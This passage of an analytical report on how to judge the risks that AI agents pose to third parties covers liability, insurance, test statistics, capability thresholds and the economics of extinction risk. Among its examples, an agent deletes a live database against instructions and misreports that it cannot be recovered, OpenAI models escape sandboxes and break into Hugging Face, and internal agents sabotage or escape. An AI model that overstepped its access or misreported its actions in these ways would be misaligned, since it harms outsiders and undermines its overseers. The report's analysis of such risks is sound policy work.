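Hansson calls the last rule a preliminary proposal. It requires the travel company to show why it is acceptable for this particular hotel owner to bear the agent's risk, whereas the compensation test requires the company to show that the risk is worth taking. Ex ante contractualism also requires a justification to each person, but Hansson explicitly lets people accept a risk from one activity in exchange for benefits from another.

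The result depends largely on how broadly we define the "system". The travel company could argue that its agent is part of modern technology as a whole, which benefits almost everyone, including hotel owners. Hardly any agent would fail the test under that definition. We could instead define the system more narrowly, as the practice of letting companies send agents into other people's booking systems under stated rules. Hotel owners might well gain from that practice if they could use agents themselves and companies repaired any damage. Without those conditions, the practice looks more like the society in which one class takes most of the danger.

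### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

Hansson and Hélène Hermansson developed a more practical tool, which sorts the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several roles. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) turns this into a procedure. The analyst identifies who has which role, looks for combinations that cause ethical problems, then examines each person's balance of risk and benefit, the overall distribution, and who has power over whom. Hermansson and Hansson's questions include whether the people exposed had relevant information and a say, whether compensation could make the distribution fairer, and whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure.

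Here are the roles in three kinds of agent case:

| Case | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A firm's coding agent damages the firm's own data | mainly the firm, but also people whose records it holds | the firm and the agent's seller | the firm, using settings the seller designed |
| An agent breaks into a stranger's systems | the stranger and its customers | the agent's developer or user | the agent's developer or user |
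| An AI company uses agents for its own research | the company, and outsiders if the agents escape or sabotage its work | the company, and later its customers | the company |

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had instructed the agent to change nothing, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin had chosen the agent, stood to gain from it and bore most of the loss in time and trouble, while Replit paid for the refund and the engineering. A regulator has little reason to forbid a bargain like that, as long as sellers are honest about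 the risk. But the executives had no part in the bargain, and they would have been the main victims if the agent had published their records instead of deleting them.

The people exposed to harm have a much stronger complaint when an agent enters a third party's systems. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in test environments meant to keep them off the internet, then used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

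The four organisations whose systems the agents entered were the direct victims. Such an organisation has to find out what the agent read or changed, close the gap and replace its passwords before it can recover any compensation. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has reimbursed any of the four. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face, but that doesn't show that anyone has been paid. The main benefit of the tests went to the two developers, which learned what their models could do. That knowledge may make later models safer for everyone, including Hugging Face, but nobody had asked Hugging Face whether it wanted to take part.

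Criminals and spies can also use agents to attack strangers. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The agent did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Some of the targets may have been using AI models profitably, so Hansson's exchange of risks and benefits applies to them to some extent. It applies less to a target that gets no such benefit or can't afford the stronger defences it now needs.

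Reid and colleagues explain why strangers are hard to protect. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. When several organisations run agents under agreed rules, none controls the whole system, but they could agree in advance who pays for damage. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and some failures come from interactions that no single organisation can control.

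Agents inside an AI company combine these problems. When the unmonitored agents at Anthropic deleted other people's computing jobs, the company bore the loss and had a strong reason to fix the cause. If such agents corrupted safety research instead, people outside the company would bear much of the risk, which they would not have chosen and probably would not know about. The company decides, benefits and holds nearly all the information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a state emergency-management office. This reduces the company's information advantage slightly, but the people exposed still learn little because the summaries go to that office.

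### The European Commission's response

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the Commission's first steps in October. Bot Mutiny's account of that report adds that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked both for more. The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. Faisal notes that the decision might slip into January and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

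The Commission may not have the power to punish this kind of accident. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers it. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and a model that leaves a laboratory by accident could arguably fall into either category. If the exemption applies, a company's customers have more protection than the strangers its experiments endanger, even though only the customers chose to deal with the company.

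A fine would also go to public funds. It might deter the next accident, but it wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

### The power to accept a risk

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, address these questions of power for autonomous robots that keep learning after release, a category they define broadly enough to include systems that act only in digital environments. They argue that developers can never fully align such systems with human values, so some harmful behaviour will remain after every reasonable safeguard. What remains is acceptable only if it is limited, if someone can justify it publicly, and if the judgement stays open to change.

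To limit a risk, Van Lier and colleagues consider its likelihood and severity, along with how many people it reaches, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, what resources the system has, and whether small harms could add up. Justifying the risk depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. Like Starr's critics, they don't treat tolerance of a technology as proof that its risks are acceptable, even when most people tolerate it.

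By this standard, Lemkin could accept most of the risk from the coding agent, but Hugging Face could not accept or refuse the risk from OpenAI's tests. A developer can't accept the risk on a stranger's behalf, because the developer is the one who benefits.

Van Lier and colleagues want to treat the release of such systems as a social experiment, in small documented steps, with the option to stop. This would help when harm becomes visible early and the people affected can report it. The proposal is weaker on the cost of safeguards. It requires developers to reduce risks "as far as reasonably possible". When the safeguard is less autonomy, this raises the same difficulty as ALARP, because a restriction is easier to call unreasonable the more profitable the agent is. Giving the people exposed to the risk, or someone who represents them, a vote on what is reasonable would address this.

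### Who captures the gains

The case for letting developers of agents endanger other people is weak if the developers keep most of the gains. The history of innovation suggests that most of the gains may go to others. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices and better products.

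Early estimates suggest that consumers also receive most of the gain from AI. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The leading developers earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. These figures mostly reflect chatbots, and people's answers to hypothetical questions can be far from what they would really accept. But the gap is so wide that consumers would still have most of the gain even if the estimate were much too high.

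Workers have benefited less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Chatbot users in occupations exposed to AI saved about 3% of their working time on average, but only 3–7% of that gain showed up in their earnings. For someone earning $50,000 a year, the time saved is worth $1,500, and the rise in pay would be between $45 and $105. Workers spent most of the saved time on other tasks, so most of the benefit went to their employers and perhaps their employers' customers. The data cover 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much, and wages may take time to catch up.

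Gains also differ between workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among beginners. But in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks instead of helping workers do them. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain some of it. Still, a tool can help beginners who have jobs while leading employers to hire fewer beginners.

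Such evidence supports the claim that many people gain from AI, but it does little to show whether the people an agent endangers are among them. Consumers as a group could gain billions while a small company pays to rebuild a server that somebody else's agent wiped.

### Making the beneficiaries pay

Liability is the most direct way to turn possible compensation into actual payment. It raises s, the share of the expected harm that falls on the agent's operator. In the previous section's accountant example, s was 2%. If an agent brings in $5 million a year, causes $20 million of harm to strangers and s is 0.1, the operator pays $2 million and keeps the agent running. If s were 1, the operator would have to pay the full $20 million and would switch the agent off.

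In practice s is often low, because victims have to prove what harmed them. Hansson illustrates the difficulty with three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody else gets, so all five victims know the cause. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so researchers can detect the harm but no patient can show that the chemical caused their own illness. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase nobody can distinguish from chance. An agent that wipes a database is like the first chemical. Agents that help criminals write slightly more convincing scam emails are more like the third, and their victims would have nobody to sue.

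The law leaves other gaps. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

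Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when an operator doesn't have enough money to pay, which is why most countries require it of drivers. Insurers also have a motive to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But they rely on losses being mostly independent, and copies of one agent can fail together. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI from some policies. If governments required insurance that insurers refused to sell, they would in effect ban the agents.

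Under the Price–Anderson Act, each large American nuclear reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, which raises the total to a cap of about $16 billion. AI developers could pool their risks in a similar way, which would give each a financial reason to object to a rival's carelessness. Victims would still be unprotected against losses above the cap.

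A compensation fund can pay people who can't identify who harmed them. After a large tanker spill, international funds pay the claims that exceed the shipowner's liability, using contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. This comes close to the compensation that Kaldor left to politics, because those who profit from the oil trade pay for its accidents. The United States taxes each dose of many vaccines and uses the money to compensate people for injuries on an official list, without requiring them to prove fault. A small charge on agents' work could finance a similar fund. The charge should be higher for operators with worse records, since a flat one would give careless companies no reason to improve. Developers would also have to keep logs that let investigators trace an action to an agent.

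Regulators could also change which benefits they count. For each group of people exposed, let b be the benefit that reaches them, t any compensation they actually receive, and h their expected harm. The regulator would approve the agent only if

b + t ≥ h for every group

The ambulance dispatch agent passes, because the residents it endangers are the residents it rescues. The travel company's agent fails, because b and t are both zero for the hotels, but it passes once the company pays them. Grouping people carefully is essential, and HSE offers a useful model. It tells inspectors to judge risks to workers separately from risks to outsiders, and to consider a hypothetical person at greatest risk. It also counts risk that a safety measure moves onto someone else. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the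 drums.

Money can't compensate someone who has died, which is the main limit on all these remedies. A payment in advance can make a small risk of death worth taking for someone who agrees to it, as higher pay does in dangerous jobs. Without that agreement, the payment makes the exchange less unfair but doesn't replace consent. These remedies therefore suit damaged data and lost income much better than deaths, so a ceiling on each person's risk of death is still necessary.

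### When everyone benefits

Developers can reply that the most important benefits of AI will reach nearly everyone. If agents help to discover cheaper medicines, a stranger whose computer is damaged by an agent may still live longer because of those medicines. Hansson's rule allows this kind of exchange, and Nordhaus's estimate suggests that the benefits of innovations usually spread well beyond their inventors.

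The reply succeeds when the agents that create the risk also produce the benefit, and when the people most at risk receive enough of that benefit. The benefits of a drug-research agent can't justify the risks of an agent that schedules office meetings, even if the same company sells both. A medicine's price also affects who benefits from it. When the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir went on sale in 2013, a course cost $84,000 in the United States, and many insurers and state health programmes restricted it to the sickest patients. Licensed manufacturers in India later sold a course for less than $1,000. For years, a patient's access to the drug depended largely on where they lived and who insured them.

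Suppose a drug-research agent lowers the medical costs of 300 million people by $60 a year each. Most of them also face an expected loss of $5 a year from data breaches and accidents, so they gain $55. But 50,000 patients have genetic records on the research network, and their expected loss is $200, which leaves each of them $140 worse off. The benefit justifies the risk for almost everyone, but not for those patients. Compensating them would cost $7 million a year, a tiny fraction of the $16.5 billion that everyone else gains. If the developer couldn't afford this because most of the savings went to the public, the government could pay from taxes.

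## Whether the risks and benefits of agents can be measured well enough to compare

The exact figures in the drug-research example were invented. To apply R ≤ qB to a real agent, a regulator would have to estimate both the risk R and the benefit B. This is feasible for an agent that does one job and whose mistakes are common and easy to count. For a general-purpose agent, either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

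### What a clean test record proves

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent fails is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it completes n independent trials without one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate as high as p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, calculates that 20 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 with a rate of up to 5.8%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

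Three million trials are easier to run for agents than for aircraft. If each task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies running at once would finish in about three weeks. But an agent that performs 100 million tasks a year at a failure rate of one in a million would still fail about 100 times a year.

Tests for dangerous abilities are often much smaller. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a test in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts. The paper lists its success rate as below 5%, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed the attack in six of ten attempts, so one model's failures are weak evidence of how the next model will perform.

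Some published results omit the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% could be rounded, so without a count it doesn't establish that nothing happened.

How much reassurance a clean test record gives also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent ten times at the beginning of each stage, and it fails all 40 attempts. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The record supports 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Many real agents save their work, which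 puts them closer to the second figure.

### Why copies of an agent fail together

These calculations assume that trials are independent. Suppose a company runs three million trials by repeating each of 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times. If an agent handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information. By the standard formula for clustered samples, n trials in groups of m are worth

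n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0.1, the three million trials are worth about 10,000. A clean record would then support a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300, instead of one in a million. The company would learn much more from new scenarios than from more repeats.

Copies of an agent also share flaws in use, so a company might add a second agent to check the first. If each misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and their misses are independent, only one in a million gets past both.

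The evidence suggests that agents' failures wouldn't be independent, even if the agents used models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models tended to fail the same tests. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

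*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the size of the correlation depends partly on how researchers define independence. If the baseline treats every question as equally hard, two models that both fail the hardest questions will look unusually similar. The choice of baseline matters for studying why models agree, but it doesn't help a company that relies on a second agent as a safeguard, because if both agents miss the same hard case, the harm happens whatever the reason.

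### What tests leave out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can apply their test results to real use only if they assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any stage in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. They can't check this assumption with their test, and it can fail when stages share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each of two stages. It would pass both once in 10,000 tries if the stages were independent, but once in 100 if one hidden condition, such as a leaked password, let it through both.

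A test also covers only the situations that someone thought to include. Three million clean runs on ordinary invoices don't show how an agent would handle an invoice that contains hidden instructions to redirect the payment. Lists of known hazards help testers choose cases, but Ziosi and colleagues report concerns that such lists can look more complete than they are. Databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may record the failures that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or most serious ones. Reid and colleagues add that researchers often disagree about how to describe even a single agent's failures or judge how often they occur.

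### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

The most developed estimates concern criminals and spies who use AI for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular test problems. Language models standing in for experts made estimates for all nine scenarios.

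The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. They agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in 2025 raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

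Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, public access would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. This would fall to $30.7 billion if defenders' own use of AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks.

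Both results rise and fall with the $500 billion starting point. The uncertainty in that figure alone puts the central estimate anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion, and the defensive assumption lowers the bottom of the range to about $6 billion. The other inputs are mostly the researchers' own judgements, so the full uncertainty is wider. But if those judgements are roughly right, the whole range lies above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a benchmark for catastrophic harm, so a rough estimate is enough for that comparison.

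The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a risk figure. Victim surveys and police reports provide a baseline for cybercrime, but there is no comparable record for agents that sabotage their owners' research. Scoring systems don't fill this gap. For example, *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates an agent's actions from 0 to 100 using weights and AI-assigned scores, so a rating of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

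Ziosi and colleagues also note that researchers lack an agreed way to combine test results, usage data and incident reports into one model, or to capture how one risk affects another. They add that companies usually judge each risk separately, without saying how to add risks up or whether one unacceptable risk should block a release, and often omit safety margins for errors in their estimates. So even with good estimates of individual risks, a regulator applying a benefit-scaled rule couldn't yet calculate R.

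### Four measures of benefit

Benefits are easier to observe than rare disasters, but the main ways to measure them can give very different answers.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | what customers pay | value above the price, and what they would have bought instead |
| Time saved | how much faster people finish their work | whether the extra work was worth doing |
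| Consumer surplus | what a service is worth to users beyond its price | harm to everyone else |
| Forecast scientific gains | discoveries that may help almost everyone | the chance that they fail, or would have happened anyway |

The choice of benefit measure can matter as much as the quality of the data. In the 2024 estimates for generative AI in the United States, consumer surplus was about 14 times the leading developers' revenue. A rule that scaled permitted risk in proportion to benefit would therefore allow about 14 times as much risk if benefit were measured by consumer surplus instead of revenue.

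The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring useful work, by counting how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. As late as April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of such projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% in November. An estimate of benefits made in the spring would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

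The success rate leaves out the cost of finding the failures. Suppose a successful project is worth $1,000 to a client, who spends $200 checking each result. Ignoring the agent's fee, the client loses an average of $175 per project at a 2.5% success rate and gains $213 at 41.3%. The index also doesn't measure what happens when a client misses a failure, or whether the project benefits anyone else.

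Controlled trials compare the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. AI tools made their tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) randomly allowed or banned AI on more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

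The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Finding people willing to join the comparison group gets harder as agents become more useful.

Asking people directly avoids this problem but relies on their judgement. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Workers may spend the time they save on less valuable tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard of little use. Even the lower figures may be too high, since programmers in the early 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their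 working time by about 40 percentage points.

Counting output has a similar weakness. METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic and found that it could reflect either a very large speed-up in writing code of little extra value or a smaller speed-up in writing high-value code. A regulator who counted lines of code couldn't tell which had happened.

Forecasts of scientific gains are the least certain, but those gains could be the largest part of B. Suppose a company predicts that its research agents will find a drug worth $20 billion over 20 years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, which reduces the expected value to $2 billion. If other researchers would have found the drug three years later, the agents deserve credit for only three of the 20 years, or about $300 million. The company could defend either $20 billion or $300 million as the benefit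 of its research.

### When uncertainty decides the verdict

In the first section, the benefit-scaled rule allowed the gas company's agent because it would cause three deaths a year, fewer than the five that its $500 million in savings justified. Suppose each estimate has a tenfold range, so that the agent might cause between 1 and 10 deaths and save between $150 million and $1.5 billion.

| | Saves $150 million, which justifies 1.5 deaths | Saves $1.5 billion, which justifies 15 deaths |
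| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes 1 death | allowed | allowed |
| Causes 10 deaths | not allowed | allowed |

The agent causes between one-fifteenth and almost seven times as many deaths as its benefit justifies. This range is hundredfold because it combines two tenfold ranges. In general, the conclusion stays the same across ranges this wide only if the central estimate of risk is less than a tenth of what the benefit justifies, or more than ten times as much.

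If the errors in the risk and benefit estimates are independent, both are unlikely to be at their worst together. If each tenfold range is a 90% interval, the combined error would then usually be within a factor of about five in either direction, instead of ten. But the errors may well be linked, since enthusiasm for an agent could lead people to underestimate its risks and overestimate its benefits.

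A regulator could require the agent to pass with the highest plausible risk and the lowest plausible benefit. The gas company would then fail, because 10 deaths exceed 1.5, but it could try again with better evidence. This rule is reasonable for an agent that saves money, but less so for one that saves lives, because people it could have saved may die during the delay.

By contrast, the gas company's agent fails under a ceiling of one expected death a year at every value in its risk range except the very lowest, regardless of what it saves. Uncertainty about risk could still change whether an agent closer to the ceiling passes.

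### Frequent benefits and rare harms

Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and saves $20 on each, or $20 million in total. Each task also has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $500 million disaster, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. On average, society is $30 million a year worse off. Yet in about nine years out of ten nothing goes wrong, and the company records a gain of $20 million. The chance of going five years without a disaster is 61%.

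Experience with an agent gives a precise estimate of its benefits long before it gives much information about rare, severe harm. An honest company can therefore come to believe that its agent is safer than it is. A regulator should give little weight to a few good years unless they include enough independent trials for a harm that rare to be likely to occur.

The developer usually estimates both the risks and the benefits, because it runs the tests and holds most of the data on how people use its agents. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the outside assessor, set the scope, and sometimes could block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include paying assessors from a common fund, having regulators rotate them between companies, and giving them a legal right to publish. Company safety frameworks score poorly when compared with practice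 in other dangerous industries, so outsiders have little reason to accept a developer's figures without an independent check.

### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

Until the estimates improve, the main alternative is the capability threshold, which most AI companies already use. Companies can apply it without estimating how many criminals will use a model or how much scientific progress is worth, and outsiders can repeat the tests it relies on. Anterola and colleagues propose that every developer strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network attack from start to finish. They argue that this threshold would make sense even if their dollar estimates were wrong.

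Anterola and colleagues' rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate is above zero. They intend this to protect against a single lucky result, but one success is always enough to raise the lower end above zero, so whether the rule applies depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Success also rises with the amount of computing a model may use, so a developer could avoid triggering the rule by allowing little computing in the test. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the amount of computing and the number of attempts fixed in advance.

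The main drawback of relying on capability thresholds is that nobody learns how much risk remains. Murray and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. A regulator also can't compare a score on a hacking test with hours saved or medicines discovered. Capability thresholds therefore work more like fixed limits and can't support a rule that allows more risk when the benefits are greater.

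Capability tests also miss harms that require no unusual ability. The Replit agent that deleted a live database needed only permission to delete it, not hacking skill. For mistakes like that, a regulator would learn more by measuring how often agents delete the wrong thing. Such mistakes are common enough that a few thousand varied trials could give a useful estimate of the rate.

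## Whether benefits can justify a risk of irreversible catastrophe

Regulators can learn from a deleted database or a crashed aircraft, but some AI researchers fear that much more capable agents could permanently escape human control or kill everyone, leaving nobody able to learn from the failure. This could happen if an agent pursued goals its developers never intended and people could no longer stop it. Estimates of the chance vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, and a figure of 75% from one forecasting group's scenario. These are all judgements, because nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened.

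A rule that scales acceptable risk with benefits can still be applied to extinction if extinction counts as eight billion deaths. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. For the rule to allow this at the shipping formula's rate of 0.73 deaths per billion dollars, the agent's owner would have to earn about $11 trillion a year. If the regulator instead valued each death at $10 million, a common American figure, $80 billion a year would be enough. The choice of rate therefore decides whether one large company could justify risking everyone's life. Economists have mostly studied the broader question of how much extinction risk people should accept if AI would make all of them much better off.

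### Trading extinction risk for growth

In the best-known model, the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction. His 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, later appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

The simplest version is a single gamble. Let W₀ be people's welfare without the AI, W₁ their welfare if the AI works, and p the chance that it kills everyone. Death counts as zero. The gamble is worth taking if

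(1 − p)W₁ ≥ W₀, which means p ≤ 1 − W₀/W₁

Jones estimates present welfare, W₀, from the value Americans place on staying alive. That value is about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so W₀ is 6, measured in years of present consumption.

The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and welfare is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. If consumption rises tenfold, welfare rises from 6 to 8.3, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

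With a risk aversion of 2, extra money loses its value faster, and welfare is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold rise, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. Welfare stays below 7 however rich people become, so the acceptable risk never exceeds 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

| Consumption if the AI works | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
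| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% |
| Unlimited | anything short of certain extinction | 14.3% |

Jones finds the bottom entry for logarithmic utility unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes money loses its value faster than that.

With a risk aversion of 2, the total risk that benefits can justify never exceeds one in seven. People would accept a 13% risk for the first tenfold rise, but a second tenfold rise takes welfare only from 6.9 to 6.99 and justifies a further risk of about 1.3%. But a regulator who compared each new model with a world without AI could approve risks that add up to several times the one-in-seven limit.

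In Jones's fuller model, people also get richer without AI, which lowers the acceptable risk. If consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway and AI raises this to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% with a risk aversion of 3. Even an immediate jump to infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

In another version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should keep using it as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is less than the growth rate. At first that product is 1% × 6, or 6%, so they go ahead. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them relative to staying alive. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the product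 starts at 12%, so they should never use AI at all. In this model, q falls as benefits accumulate, so a regulator who kept q constant would permit too much risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer more than higher incomes

Suppose AI doubled everyone's remaining years of life but left incomes unchanged. If each year counts equally, welfare doubles from 6 to 12 and the acceptable risk of catastrophe is 50%. With a risk aversion of 2, no amount of money could justify even a 15% risk. Longer lives can justify more risk because extra money buys things of diminishing value, such as a second car, while a healthy year at 90 may be worth as much as one at 40.

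Jones's fuller model includes an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and it discounts future welfare by 1% a year. The total value of a life with steady welfare is proportional to 1/(1% + 1%), or 50, without the AI and 1/(1% + 0.5%), or 67, with it. That gain alone justifies a risk of up to 25%. With growth of 10% a year and a risk aversion of 2, the lower death rate raises the limit from 4.9% to 29%.

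Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth and people barely discount the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because generations of people would live longer. A regulator couldn't base a limit on a model whose result changes this much with one contested assumption. The regulator would also have to subtract from the benefits any medical progress that safer, more specialised AI could deliver.

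Jones acknowledges that these models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it that way would lower the limits on acceptable risk.

### What it is worth spending to reduce the risk

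In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity during the pandemic.

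In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

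None of these figures includes the value of future generations. If future generations count for as much as an equal number of people alive today, with lives worth twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the main example's figure rises to 29.5%. The exact percentages depend on guesses about how well safety work succeeds. But even far smaller sums would hugely increase safety spending, so a developer that accepts a 1% extinction risk for the sake of progress has probably left a lot of worthwhile safety work undone.

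### Counting the people who will die anyway

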